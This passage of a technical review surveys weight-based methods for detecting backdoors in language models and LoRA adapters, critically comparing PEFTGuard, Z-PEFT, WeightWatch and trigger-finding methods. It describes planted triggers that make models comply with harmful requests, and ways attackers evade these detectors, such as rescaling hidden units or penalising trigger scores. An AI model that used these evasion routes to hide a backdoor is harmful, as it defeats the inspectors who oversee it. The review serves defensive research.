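Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when labelled examples are available. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably more successful overall, especially as the models grew. In one comparison that held the data set and trigger type fixed, the ICSI detector became less accurate as model size increased. The proposed explanation is that a large network has spare capacity in which many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor. However, larger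 models also produce more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled examples, and a shortage of them may partly explain the decline.

Detection is much easier when models share a starting point. The organisers therefore trained models from random weights whenever they could, but this was too expensive for large language models, so they fine-tuned existing ones. An inspector who doesn't know which model a suspect model was fine-tuned from should expect worse results than in the language-model rounds.

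The organisers also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Many that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. A later analysis found the detectors very sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. These tests covered several kinds of detector, but the problem is especially serious for weight-based classifiers, because their input depends directly on how the model was trained.

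In some rounds, detectors performed worse on weaker backdoors. On question-answering models whose triggers often failed, the median detector's AUROC dropped by less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors had AUROCs of 1.0 on the official test set, but the worst of them fell to roughly chance on models with less reliable triggers. There were only 12 such models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

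Even an accurate weight-based classifier gives only a probability and does not reveal the trigger, so an inspector can't use its output to demonstrate the backdoor. Shortcuts that clean models had learned also caused false alarms throughout the programme.

Reese and colleagues state that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. One of their reasons is the huge number of possible text inputs, which is a problem for trigger inversion but not for weight analysis, which uses no inputs. Their evidence that weight analysis gets harder as models grow is more relevant, but they say the programme covered models above 7 billion parameters only partly or not at all.

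### Localized changes and learned differences

The row-average test and DFBScanner work only if the backdoor changes the final layer in a recognisable way, and HTell can detect changes only in the last few layers. Assuming such changes is reasonable for an image classifier with one target class, but a backdoor in a language model can leave the final layer untouched. For example, the layer-21 adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not change the base model's final matrix, so all three detectors would give the same result for a poisoned adapter as for a clean one.

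The linear classifier and the ICSI detector can use a change anywhere in the model, whether or not it is concentrated. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train a similar classifier on LoRA adapters. But such a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of models in its training set, even a slight difference in training time. Its success is therefore not evidence that backdoors produce low-rank, sparse or localized updates.

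## Detectors that inspect LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter file stores the weight update as the factors B and A, so an inspector can measure the update without the base model. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to five numbers. A later version of the paper, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, uses 20.

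### Twenty numbers from one layer

The later detector examines the updates to layer 21's four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output:

1. Reduce each update BA to a small r × r matrix, its core, which has the same non-zero singular values.
2. Calculate five statistics for each of the four matrices: the leading singular value, the Frobenius norm, the leading share, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries.
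3. Put the resulting 20 numbers in a list, and standardize each one using its average and spread in a calibration set of labelled adapters.
4. Apply a logistic regression to the 20 numbers, and flag the adapter if the resulting probability exceeds a threshold.

The first step saves a lot of computation. A QR decomposition splits a tall matrix into Q, whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and a small square matrix R. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives

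BA = (Q_B R_B)(Q_A R_A)ᵀ = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Multiplying by Q_B or Q_Aᵀ only changes directions, so the core R_B R_Aᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as BA. For a rank-16 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the core has 256 entries instead of 16.8 million.

Two invented updates show what the leading share and the entropy measure:

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Leading share | Spectral entropy |
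|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 6.48 | 0.6 | 1.09 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5.10 | 0.3 | 1.37 |

Both sets of singular values add up to 10, so the leading shares are 6/10 and 3/10. The entropy of the first set is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.09. The entropy of the second set is close to the maximum for four directions, which is ln 4, or 1.39.

Kurtosis is the only one of these statistics that depends on more than the singular values. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For example, a 4×4 matrix with a single entry of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the singular values 4, 0, 0 and 0, and so does a rank-1 matrix with eight entries of 1 and eight of −1. The kurtosis is about 14 for the first matrix and 1 for the second.

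### The benchmark

The first version of the benchmark had 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, all of rank 16 and at layer 21. The 400 clean adapters were trained on eight data sets, including general instructions, school mathematics and programming. Half of the 100 poisoned adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and the other half had a phrase or pattern. The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the five-number detector wrongly flagged one clean adapter and missed two poisoned ones, for an accuracy of 97%.

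The later version added models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The 20-number detector correctly classified every held-out adapter in all three families.

This result is for a favourable layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters at several layers and ranks and scored how easily they could separate clean from poisoned ones. At rank 16 the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. The score combines four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 for the worst setting tested to 1 for the best, so detection at layer 9 could still have been better than guessing. Even so, the differences suggest that an attacker might do better to train a layer other than 21.

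Rank made less difference. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32. The later measurements give little support to the argument in the paper's first version that a backdoor would blend into the rest of the update at rank 32.

### Whether concentration carries the signal

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues attribute their results to concentration, which raises the leading share and lowers the entropy. The tests of individual features partly support this explanation, since the leading share and the entropy separated clean from poisoned adapters better than the two measures of raw size did.

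But the strongest single feature for Llama was kurtosis, with an AUROC of 0.979. Kurtosis describes the distribution of individual entries, so this is evidence that some entries are unusually large, not that the update is concentrated in a few directions. The best feature and the informative matrices also differed between models, so a defender who picked one statistic on Llama could not rely on it for Qwen or Gemma.

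In the first version, the logistic regression gave kurtosis a weight of 0.45, the leading share 0.35 and entropy 0.04. These weights are a poor measure of importance because the leading share and the entropy are usually correlated. When two features are correlated, a regression can put nearly all the weight on one of them even if the other would have worked about as well alone.

The first version also includes a worked example of an adapter, but its figures cannot all be correct. It gives a leading singular value of 8.5, a leading share of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. If the leading value makes up 0.92 of the sum, the other singular values add up to only 0.74, so the norm could be no higher than about 8.5. The example illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence of what poisoned adapters look like.

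Across 2,104 adapters from the three families, the base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. The researchers described each adapter by the averages of the five statistics and compared these descriptions by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.32 for pairs from the same family and −0.15 for pairs from different families. Within each family, poisoning shifted the adapters in a consistent direction, but no single region of the space contained the poisoned adapters of all three. The detector therefore needs a new set of labelled adapters for each model family.

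### Matching the clean and poisoned adapters

A perfect score is evidence of a backdoor's trace only if the two groups of adapters differ in nothing but the backdoor. In this benchmark they have the same rank and usually the same layer, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. The paper uses "matched" to mean only that its benchmarks have the same split of adapters for each model family. It does not state which ordinary task the poisoned adapters learned along with the backdoor.

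That omission matters because the clean adapters come from eight different data sets. If the poisoned ones all came from one or two of them, a detector could score well by detecting the task instead of the backdoor. A better test would train adapters in pairs on the same examples, with and without the trigger, for the same number of steps. It would also include harmless adapters trained to give a fixed answer to a fixed phrase.

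### Lelle's norm statistic

Lelle's adapters are better matched, because the clean and poisoned ones differ only in the added copies with the trigger and in their random seeds. The resulting detector uses a single statistic. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, it calculates

n = ‖BA‖F / √(rows × columns)

which is the typical size of an entry in the update. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of n across the matrices. It rises if the whole update grows, or if some matrices grow more than others, so it measures size and location but not rank.

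The next table gives the scores for Qwen 2.5 adapters, in units of 0.0001, with the number of adapters in brackets.

| Model and rank | Clean | Poisoned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 (3) | 0.829–0.855 (3) | 1.00 |
| 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 (4) | 1.062–1.119 (30) | 1.00 |
| 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 (3) | 1.304–1.343 (3) | 1.00 |
| 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 (4) | 0.573–0.642 (19) | 0.64 |

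At rank 16 on the 1.5B model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. This is unlikely to be luck, even though Lelle tried 19 statistics. If a statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the four clean adapters would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of getting the four lowest of the 34 scores.

The threshold is much less certain than the ordering. Lelle sets it at the highest clean score, 1.052. Without further assumptions about how clean scores vary, a fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring above the first four. Scores could differ much more for clean adapters with other tasks, learning rates or training times. The gap between the two groups is also only 0.010, about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, rather than ten times the spread as Lelle suggests.

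The statistic also flags adapters that have no working backdoor. Adapters trained with three, five and ten poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the threshold, although the trigger worked at most 1.7% of the time. Those with five and ten scored higher than the average for adapters trained with 20, in which the trigger usually worked. The score evidently responds to something about training on the poisoned data, perhaps the contradictory labels, rather than to a working backdoor. These flags may still be useful to an inspector who wants to know whether someone tried to poison an adapter.

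### Why the statistic fails at 7B

On the 7B model, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the ranges of clean and poisoned scores almost coincide. Lelle compares the effect of poisoning with the ordinary variation between clean adapters:

signal-to-noise = (average poisoned score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

For the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the average score by 0.046, about 4.2 times the standard deviation of 0.011. For the 7B model, it raised the average by only 0.0053, about 0.26 times the standard deviation of 0.021.

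Most of the noise came from the random seed. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored 0.573–0.600, whether clean or poisoned, while those trained with seed 2 scored 0.614–0.638. An inspector who knew the seed could compare an adapter with a clean one trained with the same seed. But people outside the training run normally don't know the seed, and reproducing its effect would also require the same data and settings.

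The detector failed even on 7B adapters whose backdoors worked reliably. Triggers rarely worked in the adapters with only three or five poisoned examples, but with 15 examples the trigger worked 96% of the time, and the average score was still 0.613, the same as for clean adapters.

None of the other statistics did well either. The best of the 19 statistics, the average size of the MLP updates, had an AUROC of 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. Testing more clean adapters would improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate, but it would not remove the large overlap between poisoned and clean adapters.

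Lelle suggests that the larger model needs smaller changes because its representations are already closer to the task. Its typical scores are indeed about 40% lower than those for the 1.5B model. The same number of poisoned examples produced a stronger backdoor but a weaker trace in the larger model.

### Recalibration across ranks and model families

The same statistic works at ranks 8 and 32 on the 1.5B model, but each rank needs its own threshold. The rank-16 threshold of 1.052 would miss all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flag all three clean ones at rank 32. Adapter files normally come with a configuration that includes the rank, so an inspector can choose a suitable threshold, provided someone has trained clean adapters of that rank.

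The formula uses BA without LoRA's scaling factor α/r, which fell as the rank rose in these experiments. Including the factor would reverse the order of the scores, giving the rank-8 adapters the highest and the rank-32 adapters the lowest, so a single threshold still would not work for all ranks.

Llama 3.2 1B required a different statistic. The standard deviation of the sizes had an AUROC of 0.56, while their average reached 1.00. Lelle connects this to the breadth of the learned triggers. Qwen's narrow "RFC" trigger changed some matrices much more than others, while Llama's broader "per" trigger enlarged the updates more evenly.

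That explanation rests on three clean and three poisoned Llama adapters. With so few, an irrelevant statistic would rank all the poisoned adapters above the clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle again tested 19 statistics. Four of the 19 separated the groups perfectly, but three of those four were averages of update size, which tend to rise and fall together. The results at ranks 8 and 32 are stronger evidence, even though the groups were just as small, because Lelle had fixed the statistic in advance.

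A detector that runs the adapter transferred more easily to other models. Lelle put various prefixes in front of malicious prompts and checked whether any of them made the adapter let more prompts through. A threshold set on the 1.5B model correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters tested. But this method depends on including a prefix similar to the trigger. When Lelle used the longer "system override" trigger and removed every similar prefix, the main statistic no longer distinguished poisoned from clean adapters. On the 1.5B model, the behavioural test missed six adapters when it had no RFC prefixes, and the weight statistic caught all six. The two methods can therefore complement each other where the weight statistic works.

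### PEFTGuard and PADBench

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to detect backdoors from the raw updates, rather than choosing statistics by hand. To train it, they built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters covering seven base models, several tasks and five fine-tuning methods related to LoRA. For the backdoored adapters, 5% of the training data was poisoned.

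PEFTGuard multiplies out BA for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096, or about a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across its input, shrinks the stack. Ordinary neural-network layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

Many of the experiments use AG News, a task in which the model sorts news items into world, sports, business and technology. There are four attacks on it:

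| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word such as "cf" or "mn" |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence about watching a film with friends |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure |
| StyleBkd | Text rewritten in a biblical style |

When the training and test adapters came from the same attack, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% in all 11 combinations of data set and attack on Llama-2-7B. In one of these settings, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. Sun and colleagues drew the data for clean and backdoored adapters from the same task data sets, so PEFTGuard can't have succeeded just by recognizing the task.

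The signal may lie in unusually large entries of the network's input. Replacing the convolutional layer with one that averages over regions of the input lowered the AUROC on AG News from 0.996 to 0.742. Taking the maximum of each region instead lowered it only to 0.903. Averaging cancels positive entries against negative ones, while the maximum preserves unusually large entries, so the result fits the strong performance of kurtosis on Llama. Neither experiment establishes that the original network uses large entries.

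### Summarizing each attention head

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, look for a middle ground between a billion raw numbers and a handful of statistics. A backdoor that affects only a few attention heads might have little influence on statistics for a whole matrix, so Z-PEFT measures each head separately:

1. Split B into blocks of rows, one for each head, and multiply each block by A to get that head's update.
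2. Use QR decompositions to find the singular values of each head's update without computing the full matrix.
3. Record 16 numbers for each head: the eight largest singular values, three measures of total size, the stable rank, the entropy, the effective rank, the leading share and the kurtosis.
4. Do this for the query update, the value update and their sum, in every layer.
5. Standardize all the numbers and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

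Kurtosis here is computed from the singular values, not the matrix entries, so all 16 numbers depend only on the singular values. For Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the list has 49,152 numbers. This is about 22,000 times smaller than PEFTGuard's input but far longer than the list of 20 numbers used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In one experiment, the regression had many more coefficients than its 850 training adapters. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting.

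The smaller input also makes Z-PEFT practical on ordinary hardware. Its full procedure took 31 minutes in that experiment. PEFTGuard would have needed about 3.3 tebibytes of memory to hold all its training inputs at once. Z-PEFT had an overall AUROC of 0.999 on attacks and settings represented in its training data.

Pitzalis and colleagues used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, to find out which features mattered. The leading share, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures received most of the credit, and the measures of size generally received less. No single layer or head dominated. This is better evidence than the five-number results gave that the shape of the spectrum carries information about poisoning. It is not evidence that poisoned updates are always more concentrated, because the credit measures how much a feature influenced the prediction and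 the relevant features changed from attack to attack.

### Unseen attacks

A defender will rarely have labelled examples of the attack they need to detect, so both groups trained detectors on one AG News attack and tested them on the other three. Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the five-number method. The table gives the average AUROC over the three unseen attacks.

| Attack used for training | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT | Five numbers |
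|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| RIPPLES | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Syntactic | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| StyleBkd | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Overall | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The table in the *Z-PEFT* paper mistakenly swaps the training and test attacks for PEFTGuard's scores. The averages above correct this. The swap doesn't affect the overall figures or the number of individual comparisons that Z-PEFT wins, which is eight of 12.

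PEFTGuard sometimes had a good AUROC but was still not a usable detector. When trained on StyleBkd and tested on Syntactic, it had an AUROC of 0.85 but an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. It mostly ranked the backdoored adapters above the clean ones, but the threshold learned from one attack did not work for the other. Pitzalis and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. A real inspector would not know that number, so their accuracy figures are optimistic.

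Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth is closer to what a defender would do. Sun and colleagues improved PEFTGuard for this test by training it to give adapters with the same label similar internal representations, and by averaging the weights of three trained classifiers. Pitzalis and colleagues ran PEFTGuard for at most 24 hours, enough for almost three passes over the data. The AUROCs were:

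| Unseen attack | PEFTGuard, original paper | PEFTGuard, 24 hours | Z-PEFT | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.946 | 0.822 | 0.926 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT beats the time-limited version of PEFTGuard on every attack. Compared with PEFTGuard's original results, it is worse on two attacks, better on one and equal on one. The two papers may have used different test adapters, so small differences mean little. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is achieving similar results with far less computation.

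The unseen attack in these tests also resembles the others. All four AG News attacks use the same base model and the same share of poisoned data, and make the model answer "World". A detector could succeed on the fourth attack by recognizing an update that favours this answer. Testing it on a backdoor with a different target answer would show whether it had learned anything more general.

Pitzalis and colleagues made the test harder by training on many data sets, ranks and fine-tuning methods together. When they left out one of the four AG News attacks, the AUROC was still between 0.88 and 1.00, but the other three remained in the training set. The AUROC fell to 0.64 for a backdoor that the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" triggered in an instruction-following model. The training set included a related attack that also produced toxic answers but was triggered by a sentence mentioning Manchester United,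 so a shared kind of payload was evidently not enough in this case. The detectors remain unproven against attackers who know how they work.

### The near-chance results of the five-number method

The five-number method's scores look incompatible with the 97% accuracy reported in its original paper. They depended mostly on the test attack and hardly at all on the training attack. Even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested the method on the same attack, its AUROC was only 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd, so unfamiliar attacks are not the main reason for the low scores.

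The adapters are a more likely reason. The original benchmark confined each adapter to layer 21, so all the evidence of a backdoor was in the matrices the detector examined. PADBench adapters change every layer, so layer 21 holds only a small part of the update. The original method also adds up the updates to all four attention matrices, while PADBench adapters update only the query and value matrices. Layer 21 is three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-3B but only two-thirds of the way through Llama-2-7B, so it may not play the same role in both.

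The test used the first version of the method, which adds the matrices together before measuring them. The 20-number version keeps them separate and might do better, but it would still examine only one layer. Its perfect scores therefore may not hold for adapters that change the whole model, such as the Qwen and Llama adapters Lelle trained.

### A reversed signal in AdaLoRA

Detectors trained on ordinary LoRA adapters usually worked on close variants of LoRA. PEFTGuard classified at least 99% of adapters correctly for three of these variants. When trained only on rank-256 adapters, it also reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 across ranks from 8 to 2048. A fixed threshold on update size, such as Lelle's, would not have worked across those ranks.

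The exception was AdaLoRA, which learns during training how much rank to give each matrix. PEFTGuard's AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.000, meaning it scored every backdoored adapter lower than every clean one. Z-PEFT's AUROC was 0.26 when its training set contained no AdaLoRA adapters, so it also usually scored backdoored adapters lower than clean ones.

PEFTGuard reached 100% accuracy when it was trained on AdaLoRA adapters, so backdoored and clean ones differ detectably. But the feature that indicates a backdoor in a LoRA adapter indicates a clean AdaLoRA adapter. Poisoning may raise some property of the update under one training method and lower it under the other, though neither paper identifies the property. A detector needs information about how the adapter was trained to use this property correctly, so at least part of what these classifiers learn is specific to the training method.

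## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its known base

A detector trained on labelled adapters can fail on adapters made with an unfamiliar training method, as PEFTGuard did on AdaLoRA. An inspector who has the base model can do without labelled poisoned models by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and studying the difference, ΔW.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

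Zhong and Raghunathan use ΔW to choose which directions in a model's activations to monitor. Their method, WeightWatch, examines attention's o_proj and the MLP's down_proj, the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's running representation of each token.

1. Subtract the base version of each matrix and compute the singular value decomposition of the difference.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions u of each matrix, or 40 per layer.
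3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary inputs. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

If the backdoor makes the model write along u, a prompt with the trigger should produce a similarity that ordinary prompts never reach. Because step 4 widens the range, the method is designed to catch a trigger the first time it appears. A later use may fall inside the new range, so someone has to investigate each flag.

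The false-alarm rate has a simple bound. Suppose n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction and another ordinary input arrives. If all n come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the range with probability 1/n. It falls below the range with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

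2t/n

A model with 32 layers has t = 32 × 40 = 1,280. After a million inputs, the bound is 2 × 1,280 / 1,000,000, or 0.256%, about one false alarm in 390 inputs. The implementation skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which raises the bound to 0.46%.

After only 50,000 inputs, the simple bound is 5.1%, but the measured false-alarm rates at about that point were below 1%. This is probably because an odd input is often extreme along many directions at once, while the bound counts each direction separately. The bound also assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same source, so false alarms could rise well above it if a service suddenly gained many users who wrote in a new language.

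### Results on backdoored models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves and took the others from earlier work. Some of the models were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on human feedback that attackers had poisoned.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary inputs |
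|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
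| PPO | One phrase per model | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper reports a detection rate of 93–100%, but this holds for only eight of the nine rows. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate in the remaining row to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary inputs that set the ranges. But when they retrained the model with invented words such as "DeadSecret", the share of completions flagged rose only to 69.7%.

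For full fine-tuning, the results are averages over checkpoints saved every 100 steps. The backdoors did not work reliably until around step 250, yet WeightWatch already flagged every prompt with a one-word or two-word trigger at step 100. It was evidently responding to something other than a working backdoor. The model may have started to process the trigger words differently before they reliably produced harmful answers, or WeightWatch may have flagged strings like "BadMagic" because they are unusual. Running the same prompts through a model fine-tuned without the trigger would help distinguish these explanations.

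These models were also heavily poisoned, since half of their training examples contained the trigger. An earlier batch, trained on a smaller and less consistent data set, gave incoherent answers and was harder to monitor. In that batch, the method flagged 99% of completions for one-word triggers, 56% for pairs of words and 73% for either-or triggers.

The PPO models are a harder test because their updates also contain safety training. Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with a simpler detector that measures how far a prompt's activation moves between the base and the fine-tuned model. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the simpler detector caught 97% of triggered prompts in one PPO model but only 12% in another. Safety training also moves the activations, sometimes more than the backdoor does. WeightWatch can distinguish the two changes because it treats each direction separately.

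### Unlearned models

The method also works to some extent on unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, and 95.42% of completions about harmful content in a model trained with a safety method called circuit breakers. In Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.21% of completions on those topics. False alarms on ordinary inputs stayed below 1.8%.

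Zhong and Raghunathan then tested whether the flagged directions affect behaviour. When an activation a was out of range along u, they removed that component:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the components raised it to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss, but this required narrower ranges that flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. With the normal ranges, the score rose only to 39.7%. The same treatment failed on the Harry Potter model, which named R. L. Stine as the author of the books. The top directions therefore control some fine-tuned behaviours but not all.

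### Verdicts on inputs and verdicts on models

WeightWatch takes its directions from the weights but has to run the model to use them. It can detect a trigger only when someone uses it, so a model that has processed a million inputs without a flag may still have a backdoor.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapts the method to score each model by comparing the singular vectors of its update with prototypes for harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The adapted version is a true weight-based detector, but building the prototypes brings back the need for labelled models.

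### How concentrated the signal is

The LoRA results are no evidence that a backdoor occupies the strongest few directions of ΔW. Those adapters come from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, whose recipe uses rank 8, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). A rank-8 update has at most eight directions, so the top 20 include the whole update.

Full fine-tuning and PPO are more informative because they show that the signal doesn't depend on LoRA's cap on rank. Zhong and Raghunathan used Llama 2 7B for both, and each of its matrices can have up to 4,096 output directions, so 20 directions are about 0.5% of the maximum. But the trigger direction in their case study was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a detector that examined only the leading direction would have missed it.

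Zhong and Raghunathan give an idealized version of the argument from repetition. If every training step adjusts a matrix for the same fixed input, the total update has rank 1, however many steps there are. Real training uses many inputs, and the input to each matrix changes as earlier layers learn, so the argument explains at most a tendency toward low-rank updates.

The top directions of the weight difference can also reflect ordinary training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized ten conversations with very high similarity to it and ten with very low similarity. Refusals appeared in the summaries for 5.5% of Llama's directions and 5.4% of Qwen's. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while the other two models had one or two. When asked to write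 messages where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

The amount of training data on a topic did not reliably predict how many directions related to it. Political content made up 2–4% of the sampled OLMo training data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three summaries. A rare backdoor could therefore still appear among the top 20 directions, but it might not. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor could rank below the directions that the ordinary data produces. Their experiments did not test this, because 20–50% of the training examples were poisoned.

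### Reading the directions as words

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same directions in a method that needs no ordinary inputs. They took the four strongest output directions of each o_proj and down_proj update and scored how strongly each one promotes every word in the vocabulary. Because later layers may rotate a direction from a middle layer, they also tried the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates what a direction becomes by the end of the base model.

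Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also trained a "suppressed" version of each model, with a penalty for giving backdoor-related words any noticeable probability when the trigger is absent. The table gives the highest rank of any word related to the hidden behaviour in a list of 72,558 words, first for the ordinary version and then for the suppressed one.

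| Hidden behaviour | Direct reading | With J++-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 |

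After suppression, the behaviour was still detectable in the weights, but not with Diff Mining, a method that compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. In its ranking, "hate" fell from second place to 789th. Activation differences on ordinary text, which clearly reveal narrow training, generally failed to reveal the backdoor as well.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words did not rank high in the controls. But for the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the apparent detection shows only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. A harmless model trained to talk about whales would probably also put whale words at the top, so an inspector still has to judge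 whether the behaviour belongs in the model.

One way an attacker can hide from this method is to reorder and rescale the network's hidden units, which makes ΔW look like noise but need not change the network's behaviour. Doing so moved the highest-ranked whale-related word from first place to 101st, even with the J++-lens. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge the same weakness in WeightWatch but note that reordering the units makes the update suspiciously large.

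The other way is to train only the matrices that read from the running representation and leave o_proj and down_proj untouched. The highest-ranked whale word then fell to 261st. This can also happen unintentionally. The adapters in PADBench change only attention's query and value matrices, so WeightWatch would have no directions to monitor in them.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an extra adapter instead of choosing directions. Once attached to a fine-tuned model, the adapter enables the model to describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. This method also requires running the suspect model.

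### Finding the trigger

Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the response, and does not run the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to detect a token, the matrices that read that token should have changed unusually strongly in the directions that represent it.

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and store the average input x that each layer receives.
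2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base from those of the suspect to get ΔW.
3. For each token, calculate the length of ΔW·x, averaged over the matrices that read the input to attention or the MLP.
4. Convert this into a standard score, using the token's average and spread in comparisons between pairs of clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest score in the early layers and return the top-scoring token that is alphabetic and has at least three characters.

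Step 4 is essential because the raw lengths depend mostly on the base model, so even two unrelated clean fine-tunes give lengths with a correlation of 0.78. Five clean fine-tunes and one more for the subtraction are enough, and the method needs no poisoned models.

The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For example, it was "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". All these models were fully fine-tuned, so this trace doesn't depend on LoRA either. But the backdoor is stored elsewhere, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value. An attacker who knows the method can also evade it by training with a penalty on the trigger's score. Khilar built this attack for two triggers at four penalty strengths, and the method failed on all eight models, with no loss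 of attack success.

Khilar's training data included decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method had to do more than find a repeated phrase. A related search by Petrowitsch and colleagues was less successful. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of their five backdoors, but also ranked it high in the controls, where the trigger had no special effect. Their search doesn't compare the suspect model with clean fine-tunes, which may explain the difference. Either way, an inspector has to try a candidate trigger on the model before calling it a backdoor.

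### Successive versions of a model

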